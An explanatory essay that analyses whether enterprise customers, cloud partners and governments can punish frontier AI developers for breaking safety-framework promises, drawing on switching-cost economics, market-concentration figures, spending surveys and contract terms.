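# Market power, switching costs and the lack of safer alternatives: can customers and partners punish AI developers for breaking safety promises?

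## How customers and partners punish a broken safety promise

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of them have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test its models for severe risks and limit those risks. Few laws govern what a framework must contain, so whether developers keep their promises depends a good deal on whether breaking them loses business. Customers may leave, partners may demand better terms, and governments may buy from other companies. Reputational sanctions are losses like these, which a company suffers because others trust it less.

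Whether punishment by customers and partners works depends heavily on the market. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and switching between them takes time and money. Customers who are unhappy with a developer but have no alternative will usually keep paying it.

### What the developers promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), under most of these frameworks the developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its models for them, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has them. These capabilities usually include helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks, and acting autonomously in advanced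 ways. OpenAI, for example, requires security controls and safeguards for a model it rates "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard.

Such promises do sometimes take effect. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, this rating required stronger safeguards.

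A company that makes a safety promise can also rewrite it. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". The board can change it after consulting a separate body of trustees, and the change log lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the new version dropped the pause but lowered none of the existing safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

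Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and grades itself on them. One goal was to develop an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early.

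A breach here means any conduct that departs from a published safety promise, including quietly weakening the promise. Whether Anthropic's decision to drop the pause counts is less clear, because it made the change openly and gave its reasons, but any customer who had counted on the pause still lost something. Other cases look worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and documented revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker. Some companies appear to have made these revisions without explanation.

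Sometimes a customer can't tell whether a change will tighten or loosen a developer's safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting its framework after a security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and with Astra close to the Critical threshold. Constantin also estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, which gives some idea of how much computing a developer could save by monitoring less.

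### Why so much falls to reputation

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The European Union's AI Act also places safety duties on developers of general-purpose models. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, so customers cannot use this section to sue.

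Because this duty is legally binding, "voluntary" is a slightly misleading word for these frameworks in California, but the developer still chooses what to promise. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reviewed the state's laws in November and found no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. According to the National Law Review, a developer must review its framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, but this duty does not by itself stop the developer from weakening the framework. The statute therefore does much more to deter a company from ignoring a promise that is still in its framework than from weakening the promise first. The penalty is also small for businesses that spend billions of dollars on computing. Some events fall outside the law, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue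 AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that one of them was a hacking episode involving OpenAI.

Reputation is supposed to give developers a selfish reason to keep their safety promises. A developer that skips a safeguard saves money or time now, but it loses later sales if its customers trust it less. If that loss is bigger than the saving, the developer is better off keeping its word. Companies and their lawyers seem to take this seriously, at least on paper. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a law firm's note to clients, mentions lost goodwill among AI users as a risk alongside the state's penalties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives as one reason for publishing its goals that customers should know where safety practices are headed.

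Competition can also reward developers for breaking safety promises, because safety work costs money and a rival that skips it can charge less. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Reputation can hold a developer to its promises only if customers' punishment costs it more than it saves by breaking them.

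### Who has business to withhold

The most obvious group that could punish a broken promise is enterprise buyers, companies that pay for AI subscriptions for their staff or build a developer's model into their own software and pay by use. They can cancel or let a contract run out, but more often they would probably give the next project to a competitor or keep the model away from sensitive work.

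Cloud partners are the large computing companies that host a developer's models, resell them or invest in the developer. They could withhold computing capacity, stop offering the models to their own customers, or decline to join the next round of investment. Anthropic already requires a designated officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its safety policy. A partner could make a similar check on the developer.

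Governments buy AI too, and as buyers they can cancel contracts or refuse to let a model near sensitive work. (They can also fine and prosecute, but that is the law again and doesn't depend on where else they could shop.)

For any of these threats to become a punishment, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody outside the developer sees the breach.
2. The audience cares about it.
3. The audience has somewhere better to go, or some leverage if it stays.
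4. The loss hurts the developer.

If any one of these conditions fails, the developer faces little or no punishment. A broken promise that every customer knows about does the developer no damage if no customer can act on it, and a customer that leaves does little damage if its account was small.

The analysis below assumes that the breach has become known and that customers care about it, and examines whether they can respond and whether their response would hurt the developer. Those are generous assumptions. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, little public information to base them on, and no standardised external audits. Some promises are easy to check. Anthropic has undertaken to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and customers can easily see whether it has done so, though judging whether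 the report's reasoning is sound is much harder. The assumptions are still worth making, because even customers who know about a breach and object to it may be unable to do anything about it.

### Exit and voice

The standard way of thinking about stuck customers comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) asked what people do when a company or other organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can stay and press for improvement, by complaining or bargaining, which he called voice. (Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try complaining first. It probably matters less when a company is buying software.)

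Exit is simple and directly reduces revenue, but it doesn't show why the customer left. A developer that loses an account in the month after breaking a safety promise may well blame the price. Customers who use voice explain their reasons, but the developer has to listen, and Hirschman expected voice to work mainly where a few buyers account for a large part of sales. Voice is much more effective if the buyer could also leave, because a developer can easily ignore a complaint from a customer who plainly can't.

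Hirschman also saw that exit can backfire. The customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones who would have complained the loudest, so a company can lose its best critics and carry on as before. Exit can also achieve nothing when two suppliers are equally bad. Unhappy customers of each move to the other, so both companies replace the business they lost and neither has any reason to change. Two AI developers with equally weak safety frameworks could exchange disappointed customers like this for years.

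### When a buyer will leave over safety

A buyer leaves over safety only if the value it puts on the safety difference between the two suppliers is greater than the cost of switching plus whatever it loses because the new model does the job less well. Call the yearly value of the safety difference *v*, the one-off switching cost *S*, the yearly loss of performance *p*, and the number of years the buyer is planning for *T*. The buyer leaves if

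*v* × *T* > *S* + *p* × *T*, which is the same as *v* > *S*/*T* + *p*.

This ignores interest. If the rival charges more, the extra can go into *p*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company runs its customer service on one developer's model and is planning three years ahead. Moving to a safer rival would cost a one-time $1.5 million to rebuild and retest its software and retrain its staff. The rival's model is also slightly worse at the work, which would cost another $0.3 million a year. The total over three years is $2.4 million, or $0.8 million a year, so the company should move only if dealing with a safer developer is worth more than that to it.

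The answer is quite sensitive to the planning period. With the same costs and a one-year horizon, the safety difference would have to be worth more than $1.8 million. This matters because models and policies change every few months, so a buyer may reasonably doubt that today's safer developer will still be safer by the time the move is finished.

We can also easily overestimate *v*, because a buyer will mostly count the harm it expects to bear itself, such as harm from leaked data, a lawsuit or an embarrassing failure. Safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, which would mostly harm other people. A customer that cares only about its own losses could therefore place a modest value on avoiding a breach that is very serious for the world.

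Because *v* is a difference, a breach that makes the buyer think less of its supplier raises *v* only if the buyer doesn't think equally little of the rival. If the rival is no safer, *v* is zero, and the buyer has no safety reason to switch even if switching is free. The buyer might still leave because the rival is cheaper or better, but the developer would have lost that customer without the breach too.

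Customers who would lose more than they gain by leaving can still press a developer to behave better. In the example, a company that values the safety difference at $0.6 million a year will stay, because leaving costs $0.8 million, but it still has reason to ask for better conduct, which would be worth $0.6 million a year to it. The developer doesn't know exactly how much the company values that difference, so a threat to leave may carry some weight even if the company wouldn't follow through.

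People disagree about how large these quantities are in practice and how much losing a customer hurts a developer, and they hold three views. The first is that switching costs lock business customers in, so a developer can break a safety promise and keep most of its revenue. The second is that business customers can leave, because rival models do much the same work and many buyers already pay for more than one. The third is that a dominant developer has a stronger reason to keep its promises than a small one, because more future business depends on its reputation.

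## The view that business customers are locked in

People who think business customers are locked in expect the yearly cost of leaving, *S*/*T* + *p* in the inequality above, to be more than most buyers would accept to get a safer supplier. Buyers that can't leave may also stop checking what they are getting, which would make a broken safety promise harder to notice.

### How concentrated the market is

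Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. Squaring gives big companies extra weight, so one company with half the market adds 2,500 points, while five companies with 10% each add 500 in total. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, calls a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among five companies scores 2,000.

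The newest market shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a venture capital firm's yearly report on what companies spend on AI. It covers spending on APIs, the interfaces through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model. Anthropic had 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The index is therefore at least 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067, and the remaining 5% of the market could add at most 25 points. In the previous year's edition, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated shares of 40%, 27% and 21% for the same three companies, which gives at least 2,770. So the index was already far above the threshold and then rose by more than 1,000 points in a year. (If a merger in a highly concentrated market raises the index by more than 100, US agencies presume that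 it harms competition.)

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, the company it ranks first, and its market-share figures are estimates. For the 2025 edition, it asked 495 US decision-makers how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by company size and compared the results with published finances. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) describes the newer sample as roughly 400 US decision-makers who control more than $4 billion of AI spending, a small part of the $177 billion in the title.

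*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) provides a useful check. Published in January, it reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI came first, with about 56% of spending on models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the executives expected 53% for OpenAI in 2026 and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, which gives an index of at least 3,457. Each investor's survey found the company it had invested in ahead, which is a little suspicious, though the surveys took place months apart and Wang and colleagues left out startups that make AI coding tools, where Anthropic is strong. The two surveys hardly disagree on concentration, since the index is nearly twice the threshold or more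 in both.

A high index doesn't prove that customers are locked in. The agencies use the 1,800 threshold to judge mergers in markets they have carefully defined, whereas a venture capital firm chose the category "enterprise API spending". Three suppliers can also compete hard. The index matters here mainly because it shows how few alternatives customers have. A customer that distrusted both Anthropic and OpenAI would have to choose among companies that together hold 14% of the market.

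The shares have also moved a great deal, with OpenAI's falling from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. This is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems, because a supplier in a growing market can lose share without losing a customer. Menlo Ventures estimates that total enterprise spending on deploying AI grew 5.4-fold in the last year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled while its share dropped from 21% to 9%. New spending went to Anthropic, and Google's existing customers may have stayed.

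### What ties a company to one model

A company can replace one AI model with another by changing a single line of code, but getting its software to work as well as before takes much longer because the company has adapted many other things to the old model.

Most of this adaptation is in the prompts, the written instructions sent to the model with each request. Tully and colleagues found that writing prompts was still the main way companies customised a model. Engineers refine prompts by trial and error, and wording that stops one model from inventing refund policies might make another refuse to discuss refunds at all. The company's tests are also fitted to its current model. If a team has spent a year collecting the cases that model gets wrong, those cases will cover only some of the mistakes a new model makes.

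Tool definitions describe the other software a model can use, for instance to look up an order, and how to call it. Formats differ between developers, but an engineer can usually convert them easily. Leaving is harder for a company that has built on a developer's own platform for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because the platform may also control the order of the steps and what happens after an error. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, an article for the news site VentureBeat, Marshall (2026) reported an August survey in which 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform. For Anthropic's tools it was 17 of 45. The samples are small, but they suggest that some paying customers are much more tied to their supplier than others.

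Some companies go further and fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples. A fine-tuned closed model typically stays on the developer's servers, so a customer that leaves has to use its data to train another model. This affects few companies so far. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's latest survey, 10% of the people building AI software fine-tune models, up from 6% a year earlier. Some of them use open-weight models, which they can keep. Wang and colleagues found that large companies were moving away from fine-tuning and relying more on prompts.

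Agents may also keep a memory of earlier work, such as a client's preferences or a way around a faulty database. If that memory is stored on the developer's system, a customer who switches may lose it. This is probably a minor loss for most companies today, but it could grow quickly because agents already account for 80% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software builders access to many models, according to Menlo Ventures.

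A customer's own approval process can also tie it to a supplier. Before a bank sends customer records to a new supplier, its security and legal staff have to approve the supplier, which may take much longer than the engineering work. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of executives preferred to buy AI products from established software suppliers where they could, partly because procurement was simpler.

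Staff also learn which questions a model handles badly and when to double-check its answers, and much of this never gets written down. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "learning-based lock-in", because experience makes the current model cheaper to adapt and the company loses some of that advantage if it moves to an unfamiliar one.

Finally, a customer may have committed to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. Suppose it has committed to $2 million a year and wants to leave after six months because of a safety breach. If the contract has no exit clause, it still owes the remaining $1 million. For a few months this can be the strongest reason to stay, but it ends with the contract, whereas prompts and staff habits make leaving harder the longer a company stays.

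The customers with the most to rebuild if they switch are likely to be the heaviest users. SaaStr reports that companies spent on average about 2.5 times what they had budgeted for AI, while the median company spent 1.2 times its budget, because a small group of heavy users pulled up the average. These heavy users may find it hardest to leave, but a developer would also lose the most revenue if they did, which should make it listen when they complain.

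Customers don't always switch models even when switching is easy. Wang and colleagues found that only 46% of OpenAI's customers were using its GPT-5.2 models in production, and that many kept older models because they still worked well enough. A company that won't switch to its supplier's newer model, which needs no new contract, seems unlikely to move quickly to a competitor over a safety policy.

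### Power over existing customers

The economist Paul Klemperer set out the standard account of how switching costs affect a market in a 1995 survey. Suppliers compete for a customer before it chooses one of them. Afterwards, the chosen supplier can charge more than a rival would for the same product, because the customer would have to bear the switching cost to get the lower price. So a supplier can have considerable market power over its existing customers even when competition for new ones is intense.

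Suppose a customer's current supplier and a rival offer equally good models, and the rival charges $1 million a year. Moving to the rival would add a one-time cost of $1.5 million, and the customer is planning three years ahead. The total cost of switching would be $4.5 million, so the current supplier can charge almost $1.5 million a year before the customer would save money by leaving. When first choosing a supplier, the same customer would have paid no more than the rival's price.

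Klemperer's account is about prices, but switching costs also let a supplier lower quality somewhat without losing customers, and safety is part of quality. The supplier in this example could keep its price at $1 million and drop a safeguard, and the customer would stay as long as it valued the safeguard at less than $0.5 million a year.

Low prices early on can be part of the same strategy. Xu and colleagues model a developer that sells to a company for two periods and faces a new competitor in the second. When experience with a particular model makes enough difference, the developer does best by charging a low fee at first, so that the customer uses the model heavily and finds it harder to leave later. When experience matters less but the customer is still worth keeping, the developer charges a high fee and holds back information that would make the rival's model easier to adopt. In one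 version of the analysis, customers can carry some of their experience over to another model, which makes them harder to keep.

There are two reasons to doubt that this applies neatly to safety promises. The first is that AI sales are growing quickly. A supplier gains from taking advantage of existing customers only if that brings in more than it loses in new sales, and new sales are currently enormous. According to SaaStr, 55% of the additional money companies spent on AI this year came from new budgets. A developer that expected to multiply its sales would be foolish to annoy future customers for a small saving now. People who believe in lock-in can reply that growth will eventually slow, and that today's customers will by then have built far more on their suppliers' models.

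A developer can charge old and new customers different prices, but it normally has one safety framework for everyone. If it weakens the framework because its existing customers can't leave, companies that haven't chosen a supplier yet can read the weaker version too. For the developer, weakening safety is therefore a worse way to exploit locked-in customers than raising their prices, at least while new customers are paying attention and have other suppliers to choose from.

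### What executives say about switching

Two surveys from 2026 asked executives about depending on AI suppliers. Both sponsors sell products for managing several suppliers, so they stand to gain if companies worry about depending on one.

Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*, reported survey results for Zapier, whose software connects other companies' applications. Zapier polled about 500 US executives (the note on methods gives 542) at organisations that pay for AI. Of these, 47% said at least one key business function would stop working properly if their main AI supplier's services ended tomorrow, and another 27% said they relied on AI suppliers for most or all of their operations. Only 6% said they could carry on without interruption.

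Of the executives polled, 89% thought they could change supplier within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. But of the two-thirds who had already tried to move between AI platforms, only 42% said it had gone smoothly. For the other 58%, the move either failed or took much more effort than expected. Flanigan gives no separate figure for failures, though a failed move is much stronger evidence of lock-in than one that overran by a month. Zapier's figures also give some support to the view that customers can leave, since most of these companies had tried to move.

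For the second, larger survey, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,000 executives. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The Calculus of AI Sovereignty* reports that 71% of them said it would be difficult to switch their primary AI supplier or model if they had to do it today. In the report, Conor Mlacak, chief information officer of Staples Canada, says, "Once you're locked in, you lose leverage." According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, the survey covered 16 countries and 17 industries between February and April 2026, and 81% of the executives expected severe or critical disruption if a supplier went down for seven days.

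Losing a supplier overnight is much worse than leaving one on purpose, though. A company that decides to leave over safety can run both models side by side for months and move one task at a time. The questions about outages and sudden loss therefore measure how much companies depend on AI, and probably overstate what a planned departure would cost. "Difficult" is also too vague to put into the inequality above, since it could mean a $50,000 project or a $5 million one.

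IBM's figures on buying from several suppliers give the lock-in view more support. While 73% of the executives described their companies as deliberately using several AI suppliers, 69% also said that this resulted from separate business units making their own decisions. If the marketing department uses one model and the engineers use another, the company has two suppliers, but each department may be unable to do its work on the other's model. The company may still face nearly the full switching cost in both departments.

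A customer can also be locked in to a cloud provider but free to change models. According to CIO Dive, the European Commission has said that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses appear to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs. But a cloud provider may offer models from several developers, and a customer could switch between them without changing providers or repeating all of its security checks.

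Neither survey's published results show how many executives would want to leave over safety. The main worries in the Zapier survey were moving data, relying too heavily on one supplier and declining service. The surveys are fair evidence that switching is often unpleasant, but weaker evidence that it is too expensive for a buyer with a serious reason to leave.

### Why a stuck buyer may stop checking

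So far lock-in has made customers less likely to leave after a breach. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, argue that it also makes them less likely to look for one. They built a mathematical model of an AI vendor, a buyer and a regulator, which runs like this:

1. The vendor chooses how open to inspection its system will be (auditability) and how much it will do to reduce the risk of harm (mitigation). Both cost money.
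2. The buyer sees these choices and buys if auditability reaches a required minimum, such as the documents and test results a procurement office asks for. It then decides how much effort to put into monitoring the system.
3. Harm either happens or doesn't. Auditability and monitoring both make usable evidence more likely, and the regulator can penalise the vendor for harm only if there is evidence.

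The buyer monitors because evidence helps it recover some of its losses. Switching costs reduce how much it can recover. A buyer that can credibly threaten to leave can use evidence to get compensation or a repair, but one that plainly can't leave may get only an apology. In the model, a switching cost of *s* divides the amount the buyer can recover by 1 + *s*, so it recovers half as much as it would with free switching when *s* = 1, and a tenth as much when *s* = 9. Because monitoring costs the same but recovers less, the buyer does less of it.

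The vendor can predict this. It raises auditability only to the required minimum, because any more would cost money and help the regulator build a case against it. It then decides how much mitigation to do by comparing the cost with the penalties it would avoid. If the buyer barely monitors, evidence will be scarce, so penalties will be rare and mitigation will save the vendor little. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

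They work through an example in which the chance of harm is 0.6 without any mitigation, the required auditability is 0.2, and all the other costs and sensitivities equal 1. Write *m* for monitoring, *e* for mitigation and *Δ* for the strength of an independent audit that doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation. The two choices then have to satisfy

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) / (1 + *s*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*)

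*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + *Δ*

The first equation gives the buyer's level of monitoring. The buyer monitors more when more risk remains (0.6 − *e*) and less when switching is costly. The second gives the vendor's level of mitigation, which rises with both monitoring and independent audit. Mitigation can't go above 0.6, because at that point there is no harm left to prevent. In this example, 0.6 is also the best level for society.

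| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Independent audit *Δ* | Monitoring *m* | Mitigation *e* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 more than triples monitoring and reduces expected harm by about 27%. Adding a strong independent audit removes the harm entirely, and the buyer then stops monitoring because it has nothing left to find. (Customers could ask for audit rights, or for help with moving elsewhere, in their contracts.)

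The same equations also show how much lock-in matters by itself. Expected harm is about 0.21 if switching is free (*s* = 0) and about 0.42 if switching is impossible. In this example, complete lock-in roughly doubles the harm, but half of that harm would remain even if every buyer could leave at no cost. Burnat and Davidson make a similar point in general terms, calling lock-in an amplifier that the argument doesn't strictly need.

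The audit result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With a penalty a quarter as large and a switching cost of 1, the strong audit reduces expected harm only to about 0.27, roughly what easier switching achieved with the full penalty and no audit. If fines are as small relative to a developer's budget as California's are, finding more breaches won't change the developer's behaviour much.

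Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers as an illustration and didn't fit them to any real market, so the 27% is not an estimate for AI developers. Their central result also depends heavily on the assumption that evidence is worth less to a buyer that can't leave. That is probably often true, but a buyer that can't leave also has to live with whatever goes wrong, so it might watch its supplier more closely. In the Zapier survey, 47% of companies had a team for evaluating and managing AI suppliers. But only 9% of the executives in the IBM survey said they understood their AI dependencies very well, which is consistent with buyers not looking very hard, though it doesn't show that lock-in is the reason.

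If Burnat and Davidson are right about monitoring, it is harder to assume that customers know when a developer has broken a safety promise. The customers who use the model most are best placed to notice a breach, but they may also gain least from finding it.

But their model can't show whether reputation would restrain a developer anyway, because it has one vendor and one period, and the penalties come from a regulator. The buyer never leaves, and no other buyer hears about the harm. Burnat and Davidson leave competition between vendors and reputation over repeated sales to later work. A real developer has to sell again next year, to old customers whose contracts are ending and to new ones who may have read about the harm. Those future sales, which the model leaves out, give it a reason to spend on mitigation.

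## The view that business customers can leave

People who think business customers can leave point mainly to companies' spending. Many buyers already pay two AI developers, and OpenAI, which led the business market in 2025, had lost first place by spring 2026. If spending moves that easily, a developer that breaks a safety promise risks losing a lot of future sales.

### Which developers businesses pay

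The most detailed public record comes from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays invoices for US businesses, so it can see which AI companies they pay. A business counts as a user in any month it pays any amount, as Benaich explains in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The sample covered more than 50,000 businesses in May, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), and more than 85,000 by October.

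In April 2026, 34.4% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* called it the first time Anthropic had been ahead. Anthropic had quadrupled its share in a year, from about 9%, while OpenAI's share had hardly grown. Ramp's monthly updates, from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, give these figures:

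| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The figures in Ramp's June update, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, imply that both companies gained about seven percentage points between April and May, although OpenAI had just lost almost three in a month. A change in Ramp's sample or method seems more likely than a sudden rise in buyers, so figures up to April shouldn't be compared too closely with later ones.

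Newer suppliers can still win business customers. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports that 6.3% of businesses paid SpaceXAI in October, up from 4.1% a month earlier, and expects a three-way race.

Customers also cancel quite often. In early 2026, about 4% of each company's business customers cancelled every month. If that rate held for a year, about 39% of the original customers would leave (1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39). The loss among established customers is probably smaller, because many of those who cancel have only just tried the product and some will come back. But even half that rate would be hard to explain if customers couldn't leave.

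### Whether Anthropic's customers left OpenAI

Two Ramp reports seem to conflict on where Anthropic's new customers came from. In February, *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that businesses were not replacing OpenAI with Anthropic on a large scale. OpenAI's customers were cancelling no faster than Anthropic's, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Most had kept their first supplier and added a second, which economists call multi-homing. But in May, *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor.

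The two reports measure different things. The cancellation rate is the share of customers who leave in one month. The 43% concerns where Anthropic's customers had been before, and "another vendor" could be Google or a small company selling a writing assistant. Ramp doesn't say whether a business had to stop paying its old vendor to count as having switched.

Ramp's figures on overlap help to settle the matter. The May report said that 52% of the businesses paying either company paid both. Call the share of all businesses that pay at least one of them *U*. Adding April's two shares counts the businesses that pay both twice, so

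34.4% + 32.3% = *U* + 0.52*U*

which gives *U* ≈ 44%, with about 23% of all businesses paying both. In January, according to Ramp, 16% paid both. Subtracting these from each company's share gives the rest (and assumes that the 52% refers to April):

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid both | 16% | 23% |
| Paid OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |
| Paid Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |

Only about a third of Anthropic's customers weren't paying OpenAI in April. If 43% had switched from another provider, at least a fifth of those switchers were also paying OpenAI, so they can't have simply replaced OpenAI with Anthropic.

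February's conclusion was also somewhat out of date by May. The share of businesses paying only OpenAI had halved in three months, while the share paying only Anthropic had tripled. Some of the Anthropic-only businesses were probably first-time buyers, but others had probably dropped OpenAI. Ramp had warned in February that many companies might be trying out a second supplier before choosing one. The most likely explanation is that most of Anthropic's new customers added it to the services they already used, and a growing minority then dropped OpenAI.

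A customer that pays both the offender and a rival is in a much better position to punish a breach than one that pays only the offender. Its security staff have approved the rival and some of its employees know the rival's model, so it has already met part of the switching cost. This helps less if each department is tied to a different model.

### How much of the revenue can move

Ramp's adoption figures count businesses, so a design studio with one $20 subscription counts as much as a bank that spends millions. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200.

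This makes the cancellation rate much less impressive. If none of the top 1% ever cancel and 4% of the rest do every month, the developer loses 39% of the rest over a year. If the rest bring in 20% of revenue, evenly spread among them, the developer loses about 8% of its revenue, which it could easily make up by selling a bit more to everyone else. The real loss could be larger or smaller, but we can't work out which from Ramp's 4%.

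Ramp's sample doesn't represent large enterprises well either. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian report on the index, notes that Ramp's customers come from many industries but lean towards technology, and the sample leaves out large companies that manage their spending through providers such as American Express. It also undercounts AI bundled with other software, such as Google's Gemini, which many businesses get as part of their office software. A model that a company buys through a cloud provider would presumably appear as a payment to that provider.

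The top 1% may also leave together. Kharazian describes them as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. They probably read the same news and copy one another's tools, so a breach that seriously upset them could cost a developer far more than one would expect from the monthly cancellation rate.

### What the contracts allow

Better evidence about large customers comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its planned public share sale. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts with no long-term commitment, which let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Enterprise customers who pay for what they use accounted for about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of the year.

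Anthropic's prospectus warns at length about the ways customers could leave. Any prospectus has to warn investors about everything that might go wrong, but Anthropic's revenue figures support this warning. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that pace, the contracts covered less than two months of sales, and some of the $10.8 billion was probably not due for years.

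A customer that pays by use can also punish a developer without leaving, for example by sending it 20% less work this month. It doesn't have to cancel anything or involve a lawyer. Ramp's adoption index would not show this reduction, because the business would still be paying.

Such a loss would hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary software company, because Anthropic has committed to buying so much computing power. Kahn puts these commitments at $475 billion or more and notes that Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use. Losing a customer would therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue but not that part of its costs.

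Customers' threat to leave is weaker when computing capacity is scarce, because the developer can sell a departing customer's share to someone else. In spring 2026, Ramp reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had frequent outages and usage limits. Customers have more leverage when a developer has spare capacity, and Anthropic's computing commitments could leave it with some if its sales grow more slowly than it expects.

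Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue harder to take away. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers cheaper rates to enterprise customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. To see what this does to reputational punishment, take a customer that would normally pay $2 million a year and gets 20% off for committing to three years. It saves $0.4 million a year. If the developer breaks a safety promise at the end of the first year, the customer still owes $3.2 million, whether it uses the model or not. In effect it has sold its threat to leave for $0.4 million a year. (A clause that releases the customer after a serious breach would restore the threat, and might cost it part of the discount.)

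Buyers renewing in autumn 2026 had good reasons, mostly unrelated to safety, to keep their contracts short. A three-year minimum commitment was unattractive when the same work might cost half as much a year later. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* calculated that the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure usage, had fallen from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer. In the November update, Kharazian reported another 21% drop in a single month.

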